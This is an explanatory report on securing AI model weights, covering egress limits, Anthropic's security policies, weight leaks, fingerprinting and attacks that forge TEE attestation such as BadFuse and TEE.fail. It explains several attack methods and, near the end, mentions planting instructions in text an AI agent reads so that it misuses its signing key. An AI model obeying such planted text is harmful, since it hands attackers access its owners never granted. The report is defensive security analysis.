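| Running MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, with patched software | About 1.5% |
| Running MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, with patched software | About 3% |
| Running Qwen3-8B on one GPU, with unpatched software | 34–39% |
| Training a model on eight GPUs, in the 16-bit number format | 10–13% |

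At a 3% slowdown, a company would need about 3% more servers to do the same work. At 34–39%, it would need 52–64% more.

Most of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from communication between the CPU and GPU. Each instruction the CPU sends crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, the software sent about 185 instructions for each step of text generation, adding roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. Developers can avoid most of this delay by combining the instructions into one batch.

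SGLang, the unpatched software in the table, normally copies each new token back from the GPU while the GPU works on the next one. With the protection on, the GPU also had to wait for each copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid's patch moves the copying to a separate worker so that the GPU can continue.

Encrypting traffic between GPUs causes a slowdown that software can't remove, and it is greatest while the GPUs process a prompt. In tests with 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, the slowdown was about 14% for 256-token answers but 1% for 2,048-token answers. A service that gives short replies to long prompts would therefore slow down more than the table suggests.

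Schambach and colleagues found a much larger slowdown on an H200, a GPU from the previous generation, where turning on the protection cut tokens per second by 35–63%. They used a small model with 128-token prompts and answers, so each step was short and the fixed delays made up more of it. They don't mention applying patches like those Asad and Grunseid used. The two studies are therefore compatible, but a company that turns on the protection without adjusting its software should expect a result closer to Schambach's.

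Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which develops C8s and so benefits from reports of a low slowdown, although they also report the high figures. They didn't test whether the protection keeps attackers out. They measured only one server, whose eight GPUs have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total. A model with several terabytes of weights would need more than one server, and the protection blocks the fastest way of sending data between GPUs on different servers, so these results don't show how much the largest models would slow down.

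## The case for controlling where model weights can travel

Encryption protects weights stored on a disk, but the machines that train and run a model have to hold them in readable form. Developers who want to control where weights can travel assume that an intruder may reach such a machine. Since nobody can revoke a stolen copy, these developers try to prevent copying, or to slow it down until someone notices. They limit who can open the weights, which programs can run on the machines that hold them, and how fast data can leave.

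### RAND's attackers and security levels

Much of the vocabulary for these controls comes from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. The study lists 38 attack vectors, defines five security levels, and sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill.

Attackers have already used most of the attack vectors against real computer systems. RAND also included some that experts considered likely to emerge, and a few that several experts had seen in cases never made public. The experts estimated how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker. The scores are rounded averages of these estimates, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks.

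In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) says that level 1 security is enough to keep out amateurs and level 3 protects against criminal groups and insiders. Level 5 is for a company that a nation state has made a priority target.

The higher levels allow fewer people and programs to read the weights directly. At level 3, RAND's requirements cover the "permitted interfaces" through which staff use a model. Most staff need the model to answer a prompt or run a test, which a program can do without giving them the file. Anthropic's record of its safety plans since 2023 (Anthropic, 2026) lists research tools of this kind among the protections the company was preparing in October 2024.

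Level 5 may require an air gap, meaning the systems holding the weights have no connection to outside networks. An air gap makes it hard to sell online access to a model. In a post about its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) quotes RAND's judgement that level 5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants US developers to have the option of level 5 within three years. In May 2025 she estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, that a few might have started on level 4, and that others were far behind. She called this her own estimate because the companies don't publish the information.

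### Two-person approval and approved software

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They belong to a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is part of Anthropic's own scale and doesn't correspond to RAND's level 3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes what an employee who needs access to the weights has to do:

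1. The employee logs in with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a reason for the request.
3. A second person approves it at the time.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

If an infostealer copies one engineer's session token, the thief should still be unable to open the weights without the physical key and a colleague's approval. These requirements offer less protection if two employees cooperate, or if a colleague approves requests without reading them. They also can't cover every use of the weights, because the servers that run Claude need access all day without human approval. An attacker who takes over one of those servers may not need anyone's approval either.

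Anthropic also uses allowlisting, which blocks any program the company hasn't approved from running on its computers. It credits allowlisting and its device-monitoring software with stopping "less sophisticated malware". Allowlisting would probably do less against an attack like the one on Nx, in which the malicious code ran inside ordinary development tools that a company would have approved. Anthropic therefore requires cryptographic signatures on changes to its most sensitive code, and extra reviews for some of those changes.

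### How egress limits buy time

An egress limit takes advantage of the size of the weights by capping how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If a model has N parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), each parameter takes b bytes and data can leave at r bytes per second, then copying the whole model takes:

time = N × b / r

A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte (TB). The table shows how long a thief would need to copy it.

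| Total rate of copying | Time to copy 1 TB | Share copied after one day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB per second | 17 minutes | All of it |
| 10 MB per second | 28 hours | 86% |
| 100 KB per second | 116 days | 0.9% |

At 1 GB per second, only an automatic block is likely to act in time. At 10 MB per second, a security team working around the clock has a reasonable chance of stopping the copying, but a theft that starts on Friday evening would be over before Monday. At 100 KB per second, the team has almost four months to act.

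A developer can also work out the limit it needs from its own detection time. METR took three weeks to notice that someone was using its stolen API key. A developer that took that long to notice an intruder would have to hold the total rate below about 550 KB per second to keep 1 TB from leaving.

The limit has to apply to the combined traffic through all exits. If a hundred servers can each send 100 KB per second, a thief who controls them all can copy the weights at 10 MB per second and finish in 28 hours.

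A developer that sells access to its model will find it difficult to set a low limit on outgoing data, because normal traffic is too large. A service that produces a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, sends out 4 MB of answers per second, enough to carry 1 TB in less than three days. The developer has to let that traffic through and apply a stricter limit to everything else, so an attacker could still hide weights inside ordinary answers.

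According to Anthropic's announcement of the ASL-3 protections, unusual bandwidth use can reveal a theft, so security systems can block the traffic. A patient thief would stay below the rate that looks unusual, but the theft would then take longer, giving other alarms more time to detect it. One such alarm could be a decoy file of fake weights, which Anthropic was planning in 2024.

Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary" in May 2025 and gave no figure for them. It expected "over time" to reach rates low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, which suggests that it hadn't reached them yet. Setting the limits had already helped Anthropic by forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

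A network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and a 1 TB drive fits in a pocket. In October 2026, Anthropic added physical security at its data centres to its goals as it prepared to run more of its own.

Small secrets also get past egress limits. At 100 KB per second, a 1 MB document takes ten seconds to send. Thiergart notes that a valuable training method may take only a few lines of code, and mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

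### Compression and partial copies

A thief can shorten the copying time by making the file smaller first. The usual method is quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits and makes the model somewhat less accurate. Going from eight bits to four would reduce the 1 TB model to 0.5 TB. Copying it would then take 58 days at 100 KB per second, or 14 hours at 10 MB per second.

Developers should therefore base their limits on the smallest copy that a thief would find useful, which may be much smaller than the file they store. But compression gives developers another chance to notice the theft, because the thief has to process the whole model inside the developer's systems before sending it.

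An incomplete copy of a model's weights is worth much less than a complete one. A language model passes text through a long series of layers, and it usually produces nonsense if several are missing. Some models contain many specialised parts and use only a few for each token, so a thief who lacked some of those parts might still have a working, if weaker, model. Even a badly incomplete copy could show how the developer designed the model.

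A thief can also copy the weights in stages. After 60 days at 100 KB per second, they would have about 52% of the 1 TB model. If the developer then shut them out, the stolen half would keep its value as long as the developer kept using the same weights, because the thief could come back for the rest. A developer can make a half-copied API key worthless by replacing it, but would have to train the model again to replace its weights.

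### Which insiders the promise covers

ASL-3 security aimed to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covered attackers such as criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten other groups with state-level resources.

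On 14 May 2025, shortly before the new protections took effect, Anthropic narrowed its promise to protect model weights from theft by employees. The promise had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was involved. Anthropic defined them as people who have continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The promise still covered employees without such access, who would find the weights much harder to steal.

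Anthropic gives its reasons in the change log of its policy. Its main concern at this level was that many people might use an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft, and added that few employees could steal the weights. But a single thief can also give many people an unguarded model by posting the weights online, so Anthropic's argument is strongest when the thief keeps the copy private.

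The change also affected a dispute about cloud companies. Claude runs in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models. Critics argued that Anthropic could not be highly protected against a corporate espionage team at one of these companies. With an executive's support, the team could gain physical access to the servers and alter the access records. The critics thought such a theft unlikely but objected that Anthropic had promised to resist it.

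Anthropic staff replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections everywhere it runs its models, including in the cloud. According to its 2025 report, outside hosts must have equivalent controls, such as audit logs and protection against their own insiders. A defender of the cloud companies added that Amazon designs its servers so that even its most privileged staff can't log in and read a customer's data. This is a good defense against a dishonest administrator, but it is less convincing against a team that has the hardware, since researchers have shown that physical access can defeat current TEEs.

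Anthropic staff also said that the scenario fell outside the policy because it involved sophisticated insiders. If that category includes anyone who can reach a server running Claude, it covers many people who don't work for Anthropic, and the policy promised less than most readers would have assumed. If it includes only people with permission to access the weights, Anthropic has to be able to stop most data-centre staff. One employee favoured this narrower meaning and believed that Anthropic met the standard, but couldn't explain why the policy referred to access to systems instead of access to weights.

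### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that a single company may be unable to meet the highest security levels, and that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones could set the pace.

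Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July, divides the security of weights as follows:

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses | Security roughly at RAND's level 4 |
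| Automate the work of large research teams | Research into much stronger security, and detailed records of AI development | Security roughly at RAND's level 4, with strict controls on insiders |

The industry recommendations are stricter about insiders than the 2025 standard. For AI that can automate research, they call for controls on every employee, up to the chief executive. They are less strict about rival developers, since companies that accept a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. This exception could cover a cloud company that also builds AI models.

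Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. It commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead or if every relevant competitor has strong protections. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one. The new policy requires outside review of Anthropic's risk reports in some circumstances, but Anthropic said in February that its models didn't yet require it.

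Version 3.4 no longer lists the attackers that ASL-3 security is meant to stop. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) still hopes to be highly protected against "most attackers", but says it can't guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future ones. The dispute over cloud staff now depends on what "most attackers" means. Anthropic's main security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027. The public roadmap omits some details to avoid helping attackers.

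The roadmap also describes Anthropic's progress on air gaps. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put less work into the physical security that these environments would need.

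### Weights that have leaked

The first of the two leaks that RAND counts involved Meta's LLaMA language model. In February 2023, Meta started giving the model's weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then make a copy. Two-person approval and egress limits inside Meta wouldn't have prevented this, because the weights had already left the company with its permission.

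A Mistral model leaked in a similar way. In January 2024, a model of unknown origin appeared online and performed unusually well. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantized copy of one of the company's older models. He added that Mistral had distributed the model quite openly.

Both cases support strict control over where weights travel. They also show that the number of authorised copies matters, because each outside organisation that receives the weights adds staff and computers that the developer doesn't control. They provide little evidence of how well a developer's own systems would resist a break-in.

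Some incidents that look like model theft involve only access to the model. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had used a flaw to get an API key and run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but nobody took the weights. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it.

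The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions two other exposures at Anthropic in March 2026. A badly configured website system revealed information about Mythos Preview before its launch, and the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Egress limits designed for terabytes of weights probably would not have stopped either one.

### What a fingerprint can prove

A model fingerprint is a feature that lets a developer recognise a copy of its model. Some fingerprints arise naturally in training, such as statistical patterns in the weights that an independently trained model would be very unlikely to share. Others are watermarks that the developer adds, for example by training the model to give a particular odd answer to each of several secret prompts.

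A developer that suspects a website of running its model can send the website prompts for which it knows the model's expected answers. If an unrelated model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving each expected answer, and the answers were independent, its chance of giving five out of five would be one in a quadrillion. The developer can run this test without access to the website's copy of the weights, which it would need in order to look for patterns in the weights themselves.

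A developer that gives each customer a slightly different watermark can also trace a leak to its source. Mensch described the leaked Mistral model as watermarked. Tracing can discourage customers from leaking a model and help the developer in court, but the leaked copy still works.

A thief can try to remove a fingerprint by training the model further, or block the secret prompts if they discover them. Someone with two differently marked copies can compare the files to find the differences. The simplest way to avoid detection is to keep the model private, because the developer has nothing to test if a government or criminal group runs the model on its own computers and publishes none of its answers.

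Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a prototype that checks whether an answer from the company's own servers came from a specific set of weights. It is meant to reveal whether an attacker has altered or replaced a model. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all the tokens that pass through its internal systems, which uncovered one rare and harmless fault. The check covers only the systems where Anthropic installs it, so it wouldn't reveal a stolen copy running elsewhere.

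## Can the secret inside the hardware be extracted?

A developer who sends a model's decryption key only to machines that pass attestation relies on a secret inside each machine's processor. The keys that sign attestation reports get their authority from that secret, so anyone who learns it can make an unprotected computer pass attestation. Supporters of hardware keys believe chipmakers can guard the secret well enough. Sceptics point out that researchers have extracted such secrets from both AMD and Intel server processors, and that replacing one is much harder than replacing an API key.

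Each processor has its own secret, so the harm from an extraction depends on what the service checks. If a service accepts a login key from one particular laptop, a thief has to attack that laptop, and the service can cancel the key afterwards. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) cites one such attack on laptop hardware, TPM-Fail (2020), which targeted TPMs and needed no physical access. If a service accepts any genuine processor running approved software, an attacker can buy a server, extract its secret at home and then pose as a protected machine. A developer who releases model weights based on attestation alone faces this second risk, because an attacker only has to break the weakest type of processor the developer accepts to get the weights.

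### AMD's static key

AMD's EPYC server processors can run a virtual machine in a TEE using Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). A small separate processor inside the chip, the secure processor, manages the encryption keys and signs the attestation reports. In the first versions of SEV, it signed them with a key that never changed. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (Buhren, Werling and Seifert, 2019) showed that an attacker could extract this key from the EPYC processors of the time.

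AMD could fix the firmware flaws that exposed the key, but the fixes didn't restore trust because the same key signed reports for every firmware version, and the version was an ordinary field in the report. A dishonest cloud provider could reinstall the old firmware, take the key, and sign a report that listed the newest version. The customer would see a valid signature and a current version number, and could not tell that the machine was unprotected.

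### A different key for each firmware version

SEV-SNP, the version of SEV that AMD introduced with its Milan processors, ties the signing key to the firmware version. Each chip contains a root seed, a secret 256-bit number. The chip applies a one-way function, H, to the seed again and again, much as Lamport's one-time passwords do. For three firmware versions, the chain would look like this:

S₃ = H(root seed)

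S₂ = H(S₃)

S₁ = H(S₂)

When the machine starts, permanent code in the chip computes the value for the installed version, passes it to the firmware and blocks further reads of the root seed. The firmware's signing key comes from that value.

- Version 1 receives S₁. To find S₂ or S₃ it would have to reverse H, which is infeasible.
- Version 3 receives S₃ and can compute S₂ and S₁. AMD allows this on purpose, so that an updated machine can still produce a report for an older version.
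- Anyone who holds the root seed can compute all three values, and the values for versions that AMD hasn't released yet.

AMD's real chains are longer, because three layers of software each have a version number from 0 to 255.

Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in version 1 to extract S₁. The attacker can then sign reports as version 1, but a customer who requires version 2 or later will reject them. An update therefore restores trust, which it couldn't do with the static key. The scheme fails if the root seed leaks.

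### Two attacks that recovered the root seed

The first attack needed physical access. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at the Technical University of Berlin disturbed the power supply while the processor was checking a firmware signature, which made it accept firmware they had written. They gave this firmware the highest possible version number to get the value at the top of the chain, which is as useful as the root seed because every other value can be derived from it. The attack worked on three generations of AMD processors, including Milan. But the attacker usually has to open the server's case, and AMD's stated threat model excludes such attacks.

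The second attack needs only software. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) first exploited a flaw in old firmware to run their own code on the secure processor inside a Milan CPU, a method they call MilanLaunchy. They then used that code to recover the root seed, an attack they call BadFuse.

Milan stores the seed in fuses, tiny components that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. AMD stops software from reading these fuses once the machine has started, but Shen and Qin found that AMD doesn't stop software from writing to them. A value that nobody can read may still leak if somebody can change it and observe the effect.

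The bits of the chip's seed are like a row of hidden switches that can be turned on but not off, and the keys derived from the seed are like a lamp whose colour depends on all of them. If an attacker asks for a switch to be turned on and the lamp stays the same colour, the switch was already on; otherwise it was off. With 256 switches, this takes at most 256 tests to reveal the original setting, whereas guessing it outright would mean choosing among 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

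AMD designed error checks for the stored seed that would have caught a large number of changed bits, but Shen and Qin found them switched off. They recommend making such checks mandatory and blocking writes in hardware. Both protections need to be in place when a chip leaves the factory, so they mostly help future processors.

### The limits of BadFuse and AMD's reply

Shen and Qin tested Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. MilanLaunchy doesn't work on the two later designs they examined, Zen 4 and Zen 5, because those chips also check the firmware after decrypting it. Their attacker has full control of the host computer and can replace the firmware stored on its motherboard. Few outside criminals have this control over a cloud server, but the company that runs the server does, and SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from that company.

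AMD did not dispute the result. According to the paper's appendix, the company replied on 29 April 2026 that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary". Its reason was that BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), AMD adds that it dealt with that vulnerability in 2021 and that MilanLaunchy isn't possible on newer firmware.

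This is true of a machine that keeps its newer firmware, but an attacker who controls the host can put the old firmware back. Milan has no mechanism to prevent that, and AMD can't change the permanent code that loads the firmware. The 2021 fix worked because an attacker who went back to old firmware received only the old version's key. BadFuse uses old firmware to obtain every version's key, so it removes the protection that AMD's reply relies on. AMD could argue more convincingly that customers can avoid Milan, since newer generations are available.

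Attackers can also forge reports without stealing the secret. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) forged them by misdirecting data inside the processor. An earlier attack, *RMPocalypse*, forged them after overwriting eight bytes of the table that records who owns each piece of memory. According to Shen and Qin, AMD answers software attacks on its secure processor and microcode with updates that raise the version number, so customers can refuse machines that lack the fix. These fixes can be slow to arrive. AMD's firmware for Mior, another attack on SEV-SNP, is dated 12 August 2026, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that server makers won't get the full platform update until December.

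Customers need a trustworthy attestation report to know that a machine has been patched. After one earlier vulnerability, AMD told customers they could verify the fix through this report. But if a chip's root seed has leaked, an attacker can forge that confirmation too.

### Reading the memory bus

A different group of attacks leaves the processor alone and targets its memory. The attacker fits an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot, where all the data passing between that module and the processor is exposed. The data is encrypted, so the attacker has to learn something from the encrypted form. Researchers disclosed three attacks of this kind in the autumn of 2025:

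| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls | Corrupted or replayed memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records encrypted data | A key that signs forged Intel SGX reports |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records encrypted data | A key that signs forged Intel SGX and TDX reports; a program's own keys on AMD |

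SGX, Intel's older TEE, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Servers that run Intel's TDX use DDR5, the newer of the two memory types. The first two attacks therefore left open whether current hardware was vulnerable, and TEE.fail showed that it was.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the interposer described in *Poster: TEE.fail* for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, and companies that rely on TEEs had cited that figure as a reason not to worry. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed for TEE.fail at about 15 minutes, compared with 45 for WireTap.

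### How repeated ciphertext reveals a key

TEE.fail works because Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption for server memory. Writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker can recognise a repeat without being able to decrypt it.

A program that signs a message often speeds up the calculation by preparing a small table of values and looking up entries according to a secret number. An attacker who has recorded the encrypted form of each entry can see which one the program fetches. If the table has 16 entries, each fetch reveals four bits of the secret number, so after 64 fetches the attacker has all 256 bits and can work out the signing key. Chuang and colleagues obtained an Intel key by watching only one signature.

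The key they extracted is used to certify a machine's attestation key. With it, they could certify their own attestation key and sign any report they liked on an unprotected computer. The machine they took it from was fully updated, and Intel's verification software gave it the highest rating, UpToDate. The Ritual employee describes a forged report that passed with the same rating even though its software measurements were nonsense.

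TEE.fail did less damage to attestation on AMD processors. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. An attacker with an AMD server and an interposer could therefore spy on a program that someone else had entrusted to that server, but would need another method, such as BadFuse, to forge a report. Intel's TEEs, by contrast, keep their attestation keys in main memory, where Sakurai notes that an interposer can reach them.

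An interposer is probably a poor tool for copying model weights directly. Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), describes the method as building a dictionary of low-entropy data, meaning data with few likely values, and weights don't fit that description well. The equipment also monitors only one of at least 16 memory channels. But an attacker doesn't have to read terabytes from memory, because a forged report can get the developer's key service to release the key that decrypts the weights.

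### A borrowed NVIDIA report

Models run mostly on GPUs, which sign their own reports, so an attacker with a forged CPU report may also need a GPU report. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, so they didn't have to extract any secret from a GPU. They then ran two applications without TEE protection, including a chat interface for a language model, and both appeared to pass NVIDIA's check.

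This was a relay, and the forged CPU report made it possible. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, NVIDIA's scheme relies on the protected virtual machine to confirm the connection between CPU and GPU. Manifold's precaution of putting the GPU report inside the CPU report wouldn't help, because someone who can forge the CPU report can put any GPU's report inside it.

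### Physical attacks and the vendors' scope

Intel responded to TEE.fail by repeating that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for the same reason. Both companies designed their server TEEs for data centres, where they expect the operator to keep intruders away from the machines.

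The position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the operator and fears a remote hacker, but it is little use to a customer who distrusts the operator, because the operator has physical access to the hardware. Yet a TEE is meant partly to keep secrets from the cloud provider, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains.

TEE.fail also contradicts Patidar and colleagues' assumption that TDX withstands an operator with full physical control of the server. Asad and colleagues make the safer assumption that the data centre can be trusted.

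The risk of extraction depends on the data centre. The Ritual employee argues that fitting an interposer at Google's sites would take several people and probably leave witnesses, because the sites have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. But KU Leuven (2025), the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to a server's motherboard, and says the attack leaves no trace. A large cloud company can make such an attack unlikely, but an attestation report from an ordinary TDX machine doesn't show whether the machine is in that company's data centre.

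A vendor can also choose to fix an attack that it considers out of scope. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), AMD acknowledges that an attacker with physical access could run code on the secure processor. AMD says the attack is outside its threat model but lists fixes anyway. It could fix the flaw because the flaw was in firmware. Intel, however, told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change how its existing processors encrypt memory.

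### Revoking a chip

If a processor's secret leaks, the simplest response is to stop accepting that processor. The manufacturer can add it to a list of revoked chips, but somebody has to report the leak first, and Sakurai warns that the manufacturer may take time to act. An attacker who extracts the secret from their own server has no reason to report it, so revocation helps only if the secret turns up in public or in an investigation.

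A service can instead refuse a whole generation of processors. This is practical against BadFuse, because the service only has to refuse Milan processors. Against TEE.fail, it would have to refuse every Intel server processor that supports TDX, since Intel confirms that the research covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6.

The Ritual employee explains that a factory reset gives some Intel machines a new platform identifier, so a service that keeps a list of approved identifiers can replace the old one with the new one. The service then rejects reports forged under the old identifier. The owner of a Milan chip has no equivalent remedy, because the chip's root seed is in fuses that can't be reset.

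None of these steps recovers weights that an attacker has already decrypted.

### Accepting only known machines

Chuang and colleagues suggest that services accept only processors known to be in secure places. Sakurai's TEE Anchor is one way to do this. The organisation that owns a machine signs a certificate for its processor's chip ID. A service checks the attestation report as usual, then checks that the report's chip ID matches one of the owner's certificates.

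A chip ID is static, so anyone can repeat it, but that isn't enough to impersonate the chip because the manufacturer's certificate ties each ID to that processor's own signing key. An attacker who extracts the key from a server at home can forge everything in a report except the processor's ID, and that server's ID isn't on the list of approved processors.

In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the roughly one second a full attestation takes. Sakurai used real Intel machines in the Google and Microsoft clouds but had to emulate Arm's hardware, which wasn't yet available. The tests measured speed and did not cover resistance to attack. The owner can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

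Several other schemes also let someone vouch for a machine:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | Probably not open to other organisations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Covers only Intel's TEEs |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Adds 300–550 milliseconds and the TPM's own weaknesses |
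| Proof of Cloud | An alliance whose members inspect machines | Each machine needs an inspection and a majority vote |
| TEE Anchor | The machine's owner | Still a prototype |

BadFuse may defeat AMD's scheme on Milan. Shen and Qin point out that the cloud provider's key reaches the chip through a channel protected by the ordinary signing key. Someone with the root seed might therefore be able to obtain the provider's key as well.

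Developers can't always find out where a rented machine is. In the first half of 2026, when the Ritual employee wrote, Microsoft and Amazon signed statements that a protected machine was in their cloud, but Google had no equivalent for ordinary virtual machines using TDX or SEV-SNP. Google publishes the firmware those machines run, so someone with a TDX server in a basement could run the same firmware and produce a report that looked the same. Google was reportedly working on a fix.

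All these schemes depend on the physical security of whoever vouches for the machine. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach a machine the organisation manages. A technician who extracted the key from one listed server could forge reports from anywhere until the organisation noticed and withdrew the server's certificate. The organisation also has to keep the list accurate, because a server it sells still contains its key.

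Accepting only known machines is a strong defence against the attacker with a second-hand server if the developer runs its models in its own data centres, or in a few large clouds it already trusts. But it requires trusting the operator, which TEEs were supposed to make unnecessary. The blockchain networks that used TEEs to let anyone join have faced the same problem. According to the Ritual employee, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so afterwards.

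### Redesigning memory encryption

The lasting remedy for TEE.fail is encryption that gives a different result each time, even for the same data at the same address. Intel's older SGX, on desktop processors, did this by changing the encryption with every write, and Sakurai says this resisted attacks of this kind. But it covered only about 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel dropped it partly because it was slow. Server SGX protects up to a terabyte, but the largest models need several terabytes.

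Chuang and colleagues say that combining this much memory with the older guarantees needs more research, and they expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. As of 2026, Sakurai doesn't think it's realistic to wait for new hardware. New memory encryption wouldn't help against BadFuse, because that attack doesn't involve the memory bus.

### Evidence still missing for current chips

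An attacker with physical access to a server that uses Intel's TDX can extract a signing key even if the machine is fully updated, and that will stay true until Intel changes the hardware. None of the three interposer attacks shows that an attacker could extract such a key with software alone.

AMD's newer processors are harder to judge. Shen and Qin show that MilanLaunchy fails on them but don't report trying BadFuse, which only needs a way to run code on the secure processor. AMD's August 2026 notice describes a way for attackers with physical access to do this, lists fixes for newer EPYC series up to the 9005, and credits Shen with the discovery. AMD doesn't say in the notice whether that code could change the fuses or recover the seed.

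An independent team could settle this by running its own code on an unpatched 9005 processor and testing whether the chip blocks writing to the root seed. If the team can recover the seed, updates can't restore trust in that processor, just as they can't for Milan. If the chip blocks every attempt, BadFuse probably affects only one generation, although a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. AMD could help by publishing how it protects the seed, which Shen and Qin say it has never done.

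NVIDIA's GPUs need a similar test. Chuang and colleagues borrowed a GPU's report without taking its key, so their work doesn't show whether anyone can extract the key. A developer who releases weights to GPU servers would also want to know whether a borrowed report still passes when the GPU has to prove which machine it is plugged into without relying on the CPU's signature.

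## Does a non-exportable key help when an attacker controls the machine or the agent?

An attacker who can get a chip to sign a message doesn't need to extract the key. The service receives a valid signature over a fresh nonce and grants access. Sceptics conclude that making a key non-exportable only moves the attack to the machine or agent that uses it. Supporters concede that an attacker can misuse the key for a while, but expect the misuse to end sooner and be harder to hide than if the key had been copied.

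An attacker can get signatures by running malware on the owner's machine, by relaying challenges to that machine from elsewhere, or by planting instructions in text that an AI agent will read.

### Malware that asks for signatures

A TPM or Secure Enclave signs requests from software on its own computer, and malware running under the owner's account can often make the same requests as the owner's browser. Some security keys sign only after a person touches them, so malware has to wait until the owner logs in. An AI agent works with nobody present, so its key has to sign without a touch, and malware can request a signature at any time.

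Ganesan proposes an Agent Authenticator, a separate program that would keep an agent's keys in hardware and sign only for processes it had launched. Ganesan acknowledges that this is a software check. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which process requested a signature, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check.

Malware authors needed about two months to get around a similar check in Chrome. Until 2024, Chrome on Windows encrypted cookies so that other users of the computer couldn't read them. Google (2024) acknowledged that malicious programs running as the logged-in user still could, and introduced App-Bound Encryption to counter them. A privileged Windows service now releases the decryption key only if the request comes from Chrome. Elastic Security Labs' *Katz and Mouse Game* dates the launch to July 2024 and the first workaround Elastic saw in malware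 to about 20 September. By mid-October, five families of infostealer had workarounds. Kaspersky's *New VoidStealer Trojan bypasses Chrome’s stored data protection* describes a later one.

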